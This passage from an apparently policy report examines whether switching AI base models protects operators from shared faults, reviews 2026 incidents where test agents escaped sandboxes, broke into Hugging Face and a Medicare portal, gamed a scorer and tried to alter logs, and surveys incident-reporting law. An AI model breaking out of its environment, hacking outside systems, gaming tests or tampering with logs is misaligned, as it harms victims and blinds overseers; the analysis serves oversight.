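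Pairs of more capable models made more correlated trades. Sharing a developer had no significant effect on the correlation, and Ross and colleagues concluded that buying from more providers "does not address the dominant driver".

The paper's test of that point is weak. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and tests seven of them, so only three of the 21 pairs can share a developer. The pairs also overlap, since each model appears in six of them, but a simple regression treats them as independent. The paper's figures also show some benefit from variety. Averaging over a very large group of models would roughly halve the variance of this part of the trading, from 0.021 to 0.010.

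A second experiment is more relevant to the hospital. Ross and colleagues tested three models, two from Anthropic and one from Google, one at a time in simulated markets. With neutral commentary, every trade moved the price towards the true value. The researchers then told all the agents, through market commentary, that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. The share of trades in the right direction fell to between 42% and 68%, depending on the model. When AI agents did all the trading, prices were five to seven times further from the true value than when traders acted at random.

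No market mixed the models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture would have resisted better. But the same misleading text can work on models from two developers, as the experiment showed. If a hidden instruction in a referral letter caused the altered dose, the hospital could replace the model and still get the same altered dose.

### Weaknesses in common

Models can also be vulnerable to the same hostile inputs. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many different inputs an attacker would need to make every model in a group answer a harmful request. If the models shared no weaknesses, the attacker would need one input per model.

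For eight models from five providers, the average was 5.4. The researchers then trained all eight on answers from DeepSeek-R1, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the average fell to 4.1. Further training on answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reduced it to 3.8. In a less varied group of five Qwen models and one Llama model, the average fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

Part of the decline may have occurred because each model became easier to attack. In a group of ten small models, resistance measured one model at a time fell by 5.3%, while the group's resistance to shared attacks fell by 15%. The numbers are estimates from a search that may have missed more efficient attacks, so the models could share more weaknesses than the search found.

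Many developers of open models use this kind of distillation. An operator that switches from one of these models to another may therefore still have some of the same weaknesses. Before switching, the operator could ask both developers which models' outputs they trained on.

### Whether a second developer helps

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. The forecasting study compared copies of one model with different models and found a large gap. Kim and Ross compared different models from one company with models from several and found a small effect or none.

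If a hospital replaces a suspect model with another from the same developer, the new model's ordinary mistakes may be hardly more similar to the old one's than those of a rival developer's model. But the new model could still descend from the suspect weights, or have gone through the same later training, and so carry the fault that made the hospital switch. After a suspected sabotage attempt, a rival's model is therefore the safer choice, even if its exam mistakes overlap just as much with the old model's.

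Kim's hiring simulation also suggests that using different models greatly reduces shared rejections but doesn't make decisions independent. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If all the firms used one model, they would pick the same quarter, and 75% of applicants would get no interviews. With different models, about 20% got none. Random choices would have left out only 0.3%, although some of the applicants whom every firm rejected were probably unsuitable.

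The most independent model isn't always the best replacement. In the same simulations, firms hired the best people when they used the latest models, even though those models were more correlated than a random selection. Suppose the hospital's first model gets 10% of orders wrong and two rivals are available:

| Rival | Orders it gets wrong | Orders both it and the first model get wrong |
|---|---|---|
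| Stronger, more similar | 5% | 4% |
| Weaker, less similar | 12% | 2% |

These numbers are invented. The stronger rival is the better replacement because it makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but the weaker one is the better check on the first model because it misses half as many of that model's errors. The weaker one would also raise more false alarms.

A hospital could measure how often models fail together on its own past orders, which would be more useful than a leaderboard of exam questions, but it would need many orders. In the first example, the models failed together on 40 of 1,000 orders, when 10 would be expected if their failures were independent. With 100 orders, the hospital would expect about four joint failures instead of one, and that difference could easily be luck.

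### Mistakes are not sabotage

These studies measured wrong answers, ratings, trades and responses to hostile inputs, not sabotage. None shows that models from different developers would share a disposition to work against their operators. A model may get a dose wrong because it lacks the relevant knowledge, whereas a model sabotaging an order could know the right dose and change it anyway.

Two models could make nearly identical exam mistakes without sharing the fault, because it may have come from one developer's later training. The fault could also appear in two models with very different mistakes, if both developers had accidentally rewarded models for hiding failures. The experiment on hostile inputs comes closest to measuring whether models share such a fault, because it concerns harmful behaviour, but in that experiment an outsider provokes the harm. The 0.396 correlation between forecasting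 errors does not mean that a rival's model has a 40% chance of sharing the fault in the hospital's model.

The missing figure also affects how much engineers can learn by running the hospital's instructions and documents on a rival's model. Suppose the rival's model would alter the dose 60% of the time if the documents were to blame. If the caught model's weights were to blame, and the two models had nothing in common, the rival's model might alter it 2% of the time. An altered dose would then be 30 times as likely if the documents were to blame as if the weights were. If the models had enough in common to raise that 2% to 20%, it would be only 3 times as likely, and the result would give the fleet and the command much less reassurance.

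## Who was told after AI agents misbehaved in 2026

The taxi fleet's operator and the military command can test their own copies of the model only if somebody tells them about the altered dose. Several incidents in 2026 suggest how long that might take. AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software themselves, broke into outside organisations' computer systems. The agents' developers had to discover the break-ins, then decide whom to tell and what to do with the models.

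All of these incidents arose in tests, training or other internal use, and none is a proven case of sabotage in a hospital, vehicle or defense system. The victims were outsiders rather than customers running the model, so the cases are better evidence of how developers treat an organisation whose systems their agents have entered than of how they treat the model's other users.

### What happened, and when

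The largest incident began at OpenAI in early July, during a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work without internet access or contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they gained both and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in lasted from July 11 to 13.

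Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. It cut off the intruders on July 13, according to the blogger Dubach, and announced the attack on July 16. By then it had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the announcement, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

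On July 19, an internal alert led OpenAI staff to the agents. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, including two that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its models were probably responsible, and told the public on July 21.

OpenAI then searched the records of its earlier training and tests. It found that on June 19, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had a record of the incident by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on emails tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on September 24.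 The agent had retrieved non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened anyone's medical records.

Anthropic started its own search on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of those runs were part of three incidents in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The earliest incident was in April. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

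Google's Gemini also got into three companies' systems during a security test in May, according to the Ukrainian news report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (bzh.life). Anthropic's earliest incident came before Gemini's, although the report calls Gemini's the first known case of its kind.

| Case | Break-in | Developer learned of it | Victim told | Government told | Public told | Other users of the model |
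|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20, though it already knew of the attack | By July 16, by Hugging Face | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | Research model shut down; GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on sale |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 10; prime minister's office September 19 | September 24 | Internal model, not meant for release |
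| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By July 24 | July 27 | Not reported | July 30 | No separate warning or halt to sales reported |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | By late September | Not reported |

The delays are calculated from these dates, counting from July 11 for Hugging Face and using a range for Anthropic that allows for any day in April.

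| Case | Break-in to discovery | Discovery to notice | Break-in to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 83 days |
| Anthropic's earliest case | 85 to 114 days | 3 days | 88 to 117 days |

### Why the developers found out late

Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew anything was wrong. The evidence had been in its records for up to 16 weeks, and Anthropic took about a day to find all three incidents once it started looking. Even if a law had required Anthropic to tell the victims within a day of discovery, the organisation in the earliest case would still have waited about three months.

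OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet and exchanging messages without permission. On June 27, responders traced another alert to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded an internal software service, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They repaired the service. The company restarted its security tests on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

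OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

News of the software flaw spread much faster than news of the agents' behaviour. On July 6, one day after the alert, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software behind the affected service, about the flaw. Security staff are used to reporting flaws to suppliers. But OpenAI's incident leaders did not yet understand why the agents' messages to one another mattered, even though colleagues had seen such messages in May and June. A hospital could make the same mistake if its software team repaired the faulty log and nobody asked why the dose had changed.

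OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which checks agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve how the system detects the same kinds of behaviour, so the claim is weaker evidence of how well the system would catch new kinds.

Victims can't be relied on to notice either. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, but two of the three organisations in Anthropic's cases had not noticed (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*). Services Australia appears to have learned of the Medicare incident from OpenAI's email. In the invented case, a pharmacist happened to catch the altered dose, but the fleet and the command might get no warning unless the developer gave one.

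These cases also give a practical reason to disclose early. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had publicly disclosed an incident, and OpenAI found the Medicare incident because it had started looking after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) urged other developers to conduct similar reviews. An operator that hears about the hospital's near miss could search its own logs, even before anyone knows whether the cause is shared.

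### From a public mailbox to the prime minister

OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal reached Services Australia's inbox for security reports from the public at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday, September 10. Staff read it about 36 hours later, during a daily check. The following Tuesday, they confirmed that the portal had a weakness. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, at 5:26 p.m. and took the portal offline at 6 p.m.

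The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute were told on September 19, nine days after the email. That afternoon, a minister's representative had asked whether the agency had contacted the institute. The agency had not, and its head of cybersecurity proposed to do so the following week.

OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", and the agency handled it much like any other software vulnerability report. It rated the impact as low, which may have been fair for a portal of aggregate statistics. But an AI agent had also broken into a government system without being instructed to, and the people responsible for dealing with that problem did not read the mailbox. A developer's warning to the taxi fleet would need to reach someone with the authority to stop the cars.

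According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it spent the gap between August and September "validating and investigating the facts". Its first notice to the agency, on September 10, was still wrong in at least one respect. In it, OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By September 28, it said the model had retrieved some, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

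In the meantime, a briefing for the minister had repeated the earlier assurance. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles also described the agents' contacts with three other Australian sites as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But OpenAI later said that agents had tried and failed to get past access controls at one of the three sites, and that it was unclear whether they should have been able to reach the information they took from another.

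The notice was therefore inaccurate even after at least 29 days of checking, and an earlier one, clearly marked as provisional, might have been nearly as good. There is still a reasonable case for some checking. OpenAI reviewed 50 petabytes of data, using AI to flag material for people to examine, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. If the company had sent a warning for every flag, many would probably have been false alarms, and recipients might have started to ignore them.

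Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, acknowledged in October that the company should have been much faster. He said some countries want a thorough analysis first, while others want to know immediately. Singapore had asked to be told immediately. OpenAI promised to contact affected bodies there as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred, but did not commit to a deadline.

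According to news reports that an Australian ministerial adviser quoted in September, OpenAI had already set itself deadlines of six business days to publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" and 12 for those needing a little more investigation. Neither deadline limits how long the company can take to decide that an incident is ready, so the weeks of checking in the Medicare case could have fallen outside both.

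METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants independent investigators to start with narrow inquiries, so that the basic facts come out sooner, and then conduct deeper ones, according to The Decoder. For the deeper inquiries, investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also train versions of the models without some of the data to see whether the behaviour changed. That would help establish whether the base model was the cause.

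Victims do not always want publicity. Services Australia's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. An agency that is still repairing a system has good reason to keep quiet, but other organisations then have no reason to check their own systems. OpenAI names affected organisations only if they agree, and otherwise publishes a general account. The victim's name would matter less to other operators than the model's version, its task and what it did, and a developer could publish those details without naming the victim.

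By October 23, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI's main explanation for the Hugging Face attack is that the agents were cheating by looking for answers to their test questions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reached a somewhat different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. After a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, they thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring program worked.

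About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. In Greenblatt's summary, the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, and some tried to alter logs.

OpenAI also found that most agents already had the correct answer but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got it. Nobody involved has said the agents meant to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

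The attack was more than a simple mistake, since one agent described it in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". The attempts to alter logs were closer to sabotage than the break-in was, because they worked against OpenAI's purpose in running the test. They are also the part of the incident most like the hospital's missing log entry. According to noze, the investigators found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were fake, which is another reason to prefer evidence that the hospital's assistant could not have altered.

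The Anthropic cases look more like errors. According to Mexico Business News, all three models wrongly believed they were still in a simulation. At the Medicare portal, by contrast, the agent kept looking for a way in after the system denied it access.

In the Hugging Face case, the trouble was concentrated in a narrow context. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. Agents that spent the most effort on reasoning drove most of the activity. The fleet and the command could check whether their products ever give the model a task it can't complete, and whether it can give up safely.

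Similar break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also weaken the case for switching suppliers, at least for this kind of fault. But security testers ask models to attack computers, often with some safeguards off, so the similarity may come as much from the tests as from the models. The break-ins are therefore poor evidence that all three developers' models would alter a patient's dose.

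### What happened to the models, and to their other users

The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had no customers. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with that model's family, and on July 25 it stopped training and using the model and others derived from it. On July 29 it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family, which it had missed for several days even though the copies were on its own systems. The developer in the invented case would have to find copies on machines that other companies control.

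Including the derived models was a sensible precaution. OpenAI could stop them without first proving that each one had inherited the behaviour, and nobody outside the company depended on them.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that customers could buy, also played a smaller role in the attack. Its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data. OpenAI kept selling the model. In its account of the response, OpenAI describes contacting Hugging Face, JFrog and other affected organisations but mentions no separate warning to GPT-5.6 Sol's customers. Customers could learn about the model's role from OpenAI's public posts if they read them and knew which model their product used.

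OpenAI's justification is that the tested version lacked protections that customers' versions have, and that those protections would have flagged the activity as unsafe. This is plausible for customers who use the model through OpenAI's own servers, but it may be less reassuring for an operator on a closed network or a cloud marketplace, where some of OpenAI's monitoring may be absent. In October, METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its protections for customers, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

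A third OpenAI model carried out some of the activity inside the company's network on July 19. It came from the same family as Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release, but its later training was different. OpenAI points out that this later training shapes much of a model's behaviour, but a flaw from pretraining could still be in both models.

Public reports on Anthropic's cases don't mention a separate warning to customers or a halt to sales of Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5. The suspension of another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, had a different cause. A customer that missed Anthropic's July 30 post might have heard about the cases from the press or from a law firm such as Lowenstein Sandler, which explained the disclosure to companies that use AI agents. That would be an unreliable way for a hospital or a taxi fleet to learn about a possible fault in its own system.

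### The pauses

OpenAI delayed training runs for its most advanced models after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests on July 23 and later paused some training, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

In September, a configuration error gave another OpenAI research model limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and it repaired the several weaknesses they found. It resumed training and internal use of the models on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The announcement referred to "internal inference" (the company's own use of its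 models), and press reports mention no interruption for customers.

OpenAI also shelved its planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on September 28, citing the Wall Street Journal. The model had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests. No hospital, vehicle fleet or military command had to replace it, because it had not yet gone on sale.

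## Who must be notified, and who can order a withdrawal

OpenAI set its own deadlines for disclosing the break-ins of 2026. Hospitals, car makers and defense contractors work under stricter rules. If the dose is altered in December 2026, in a hospital in the European Union or the United States, several laws may require a report. Under nearly all of them, the report goes to a regulator. Several apply only after somebody has been hurt, and none clearly obliges the developer to warn the taxi fleet or the military command.

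| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Deadline | Does the near miss count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | National product-safety authority or the EU's AI Office | Death, serious harm or certain other damage | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No, and the duty has little practical effect before December 2027 |
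| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of one of the most capable models | AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | No |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Device maker | National authority | Incident that led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in health | 15 days; 10 or 2 in graver cases | Yes, if the assistant is a medical device |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Hospital | National cybersecurity authority | Significant incident | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 for a fuller notice | Arguably |
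| California SB 53 | Developer | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or injury is imminent | Only if the model deceived its developer and catastrophic risk rose |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Developer | Department of Financial Services | Nearly the same as California's | 72 hours; 24 if death or injury is imminent | As in California |
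| FDA rule for device makers | Device maker | FDA | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 days; 5 working days in urgent cases | Yes, if the assistant is a medical device |
| FDA rule for hospitals | Hospital | Device maker, and the FDA for deaths | Death or serious injury | 10 working days | No |
| US vehicle-defect rule | Maker of the vehicle or its equipment | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk | 5 working days after the maker identifies it | Only if the cars have the defect |
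| Pentagon cyber clause | Defense contractor | Defense Department | Cyber incident affecting covered systems or data | 72 hours | Not for an event at a hospital |
| US critical-infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | Covered operator | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Substantial cyber incident | 72 hours, once a final rule takes effect | Probably not |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act keeps its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices and AI used for listed purposes, such as hiring or running a power grid. The European Commission's *Article 73*, an online copy of the amended law, gives the provider of a high-risk system up to 15 days to report a serious incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries.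 A provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. This would have suited the Medicare case, in which OpenAI spent weeks checking and still got a detail wrong.

The near miss doesn't qualify, because the Act's definition of a serious incident covers only those that directly or indirectly lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a disruption of the kind just described, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* counts medical treatment to prevent a life-threatening injury as serious harm. So if a nurse had given the drug and the patient had needed emergency treatment, the incident would have met the definition. It falls outside the definition because the pharmacist acted quickly, although the evidence about the base model is much the same.

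The first purpose of the reporting duty, according to the Commission's guidance, is early warning of harmful patterns. Limiting reports to serious incidents could delay that warning when many products share a model, because a near miss may be the earliest sign anyone gets. The Commission argues that the limit spares authorities reports that need no action, which is a fair concern because AI systems often make harmless mistakes.

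It is also doubtful that Article 73 applies to anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the Act's high-risk rules until December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. But the postponed rules are in three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, Article 73 has therefore applied since August 2, 2026, the date the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave before the delay.

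But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the test for whether a system is high-risk is in the postponed sections. In its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, also treats the reporting duty as postponed. Its reading doesn't bind courts or other authorities, but it's hard to see who could owe a report before the rules that define a high-risk system are in force.

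Many products will be exempt for longer. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its maker significantly changes its design. One unit sold before that date exempts later units of the same type. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities, which could include public hospitals, must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. The Omnibus does not settle whether a new version of the base model is a significant change of design. If it isn't, a hospital assistant launched in 2026 could run on a succession of new models without its maker ever having to file a report under Article 73.

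Even after the delay, Article 73 would barely apply to the three invented products. For medical devices, it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so a death from a wrong dose would fall under medical-device law. It doesn't cover vehicles because they have their own safety legislation, and the Act as a whole doesn't cover purely military systems. If the assistant isn't a medical device, it probably isn't high-risk, because the list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage but not ordinary drug orders.

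The EU's older medical-device rules deal better with near misses. The Medical Device Regulation counts an incident as serious if it "might have led" to a patient's death or a serious decline in health. A lethal dose that a pharmacist stopped meets that definition, and the health-software company would normally have 15 days to report it. These rules apply only if the assistant is a medical device. Software that recommends or changes doses probably is one, while software that only tidies up a doctor's notes probably isn't.

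The hospital may also have to report the incident under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law. NIS2 covers incidents "capable of causing" severe disruption, according to the European Commission's guidance. One changed order would hardly disrupt a hospital, but the directive also covers incidents capable of causing considerable damage to other people. A lawyer could argue that the assistant compromised the integrity of a medication record and might have killed someone. If that argument failed, the hospital could still file a voluntary report, which NIS2 expressly allows for near misses.

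### What the developer owes in Europe

Article 55 of the AI Act applies directly to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. It requires them to report relevant information about serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). The duty began on August 2, 2025 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*), and the Omnibus did not delay it (National Law Review).

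Despite the military exclusion, a developer that also sells the base model to hospitals and car makers has to follow the rules for general-purpose models, so it would still have to report a serious incident in a civilian product.

Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Commitment 9 of the code turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
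- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

A near miss alone does not trigger any of these reporting deadlines. If a serious incident occurs, the developer's report should include related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. The AI Office might therefore learn of the altered dose only as background in a report on a later case in which a patient was hurt.

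According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code is voluntary, and its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. The chapter also warns that information about an incident is often scattered and may be lost before the developer learns of the incident. In the invented case, the cloud company and the hospital hold the logs, so the developer might never learn of the near miss unless one of them reports it.

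### Deceiving the developer: California and New York

California's SB 53 can apply when nobody has been hurt. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve harm: access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke deception.

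*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out that deception must be reported only if it also increases catastrophic risk. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One altered dose is far below that. The developer would have to conclude that the behaviour made an incident of that size materially more likely, perhaps because the same weights run in many hospitals.

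The wording about who was deceived is an even bigger obstacle. The law covers deception of the developer, but the assistant's missing log entry misled the hospital. If the model ran on the developer's own servers and the developer relied on those logs to monitor it, the omission might have deceived the developer too. On a cloud marketplace where the developer can't see the logs, it could hardly have done so. A model could therefore deceive many operators without triggering this part of the law.

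A developer with a reportable incident must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). If death or serious injury is imminent, the limit is 24 hours. CounselStack shows that the state's code also lets members of the public report, so the pharmacist could write to the office without waiting for the developer. It's less clear what the office would do with the letter, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the consequences of company reports are uncertain too.

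New York's RAISE Act uses similar definitions but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it would not cover an incident in December 2026. According to Davis Polk, reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may accept compliance with federal rules instead.

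A New York report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California requires the same four items. Neither list includes the model's other customers, so an official who wanted to warn them would have to ask the developer for their names.

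### US rules for hospitals, cars and defense

The FDA's reporting rule for medical device makers comes closest to what a shared fault requires. A maker must report a malfunction if its recurrence in that device, or in a similar one the maker sells, would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. The maker normally has 30 days to report, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

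A malfunction here is any failure to perform as intended, so nobody has to decide whether the assistant meant to change the dose. If the health-software company sells a similar device built on the same base model, it must consider that device too, but it doesn't have to consider the taxi, which another company makes.

The assistant might not be a medical device under US law. Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions, if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An assistant that changes an order and conceals the change seems a poor fit for that exclusion, although its maker probably designed and sold it as something doctors could check. The hospital has a narrower duty. It must report deaths and serious injuries connected with a device, but it can choose whether to report a malfunction that hurt nobody.

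NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires a car maker to report a safety defect in its cars within five working days of determining that the defect exists, even if no car has crashed. A fault in a hospital does not amount to a defect in a taxi, so the car maker would have to hear about the altered dose, test its own version of the model and conclude that its cars were unsafe before this duty applied. NHTSA separately collects reports on certain crashes involving automated driving, but that requirement would not cover the hospital incident.

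The Pentagon's procurement rules require many contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. They define a cyber incident as an action taken through computer networks that compromises an information system or its data, or has an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on them. The word "potentially" means the definition could cover a near miss. But the rule applies to the contractor's own systems that hold protected defense information, and to its ability to provide certain critical support, so an event in a hospital doesn't trigger it. If the summariser left out a report while running on a closed military network, the military's internal procedures would probably apply, and few of those are public.

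The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) has the widest reach across industries of any federal reporting law. Once CISA's final rule takes effect, covered operators will have to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. They are expected to include larger hospitals and many defense contractors. CISA proposed the rule in 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026.

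CIRCIA would probably not cover the altered dose anyway. The law excludes events that only threaten to compromise information or systems. That exclusion doesn't apply here because the assistant altered a real record, but one corrected order is unlikely to be a "substantial" incident. Like most cybersecurity law, CIRCIA also concerns events that occur "without lawful authority", which fits an intruder better than software the hospital bought and gave access to its records.

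### Whether anyone must warn the other operators

Reports to regulators don't directly warn other users of the same base model. The fleet and the command need a warning from the hospital or the developer, but none of the rules in the table clearly requires one.

Several laws do require companies to warn other users of the same product. An EU medical-device maker that takes corrective action in the field must send a safety notice to the product's users. A US car maker that finds a safety defect must notify the vehicles' owners as well as NHTSA. Under these rules, the health-software company's other hospitals would learn of a recall of its assistant. The taxi fleet would learn of a recall of the cars but not of the assistant, because the law treats the two as unrelated products.

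If a defective part is in vehicles from more than one maker, US vehicle law requires both the part's maker and each vehicle maker to report the defect. NHTSA said in 2016 that it regards software as vehicle equipment, so this rule could in principle cover a base model that several car makers use. However, whether a general-purpose model counts as vehicle equipment is largely untested, and the rule doesn't apply outside the car industry.

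The best legal argument for a general warning is that Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to give integrators documentation and keep it up to date. A tendency to alter doses and hide the change is surely a limitation that belongs in that documentation. If the developer confirmed the tendency, Article 53 would seem to require an update available to both the car maker and the hospital's supplier.

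A documentation update would be a weak warning. Article 53 sets no deadline for telling integrators about a fault, and an integrator might not notice a changed paragraph in a long document. The update would also go only to the integrator, which might not pass it on to the taxi fleet. And the developer could say, perhaps for months, that it hadn't confirmed anything.

The voluntary code goes a little further in principle. The European Commission's chapter on safety and security recognises the importance of cooperation between developers and the companies that build on their models, which may include agreements to share information about risks. It sets no deadline for sharing and does not specify who must receive the information.

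Operators could write a stronger duty to report into their contracts. The fleet could require its car maker to report any suspected sabotage involving the base model within 24 hours, and the car maker could require the same of the developer. Each contract in the chain would need the same clause, and a small integrator may have little power to change a large developer's standard terms. The Pentagon has more bargaining power than most buyers. A developer that has promised the hospital confidentiality may also need the hospital's permission before describing the incident to anyone else, unless their contract makes an exception for safety.

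The risk of being sued is another reason to warn. In many US states, a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn about a danger it discovered after the sale, although courts have not settled whether a base model counts as a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and can make the supplier of a defective component liable. Neither law sets a deadline for warning the fleet, and fear of lawsuits may also discourage a developer from putting its suspicions in writing.

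The hospital has the most direct evidence but may have the least reason to share it. Under the AI Act's postponed rules, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, which the European Commission's guidance interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider can't be reached, the deployer takes over its reporting duties. Another postponed rule requires a deployer to tell the provider and suspend use when it has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk, even if nobody has been hurt. That rule comes closer to covering the near miss, but the warning still goes to the provider and the authorities. The hospital doesn't have to find out who else uses the base model and has no practical way to do so.

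### Passing a warning across sectors and into classified systems

The law often allows a regulator that receives the hospital's report to warn the other operators, within limits that differ by regulator.

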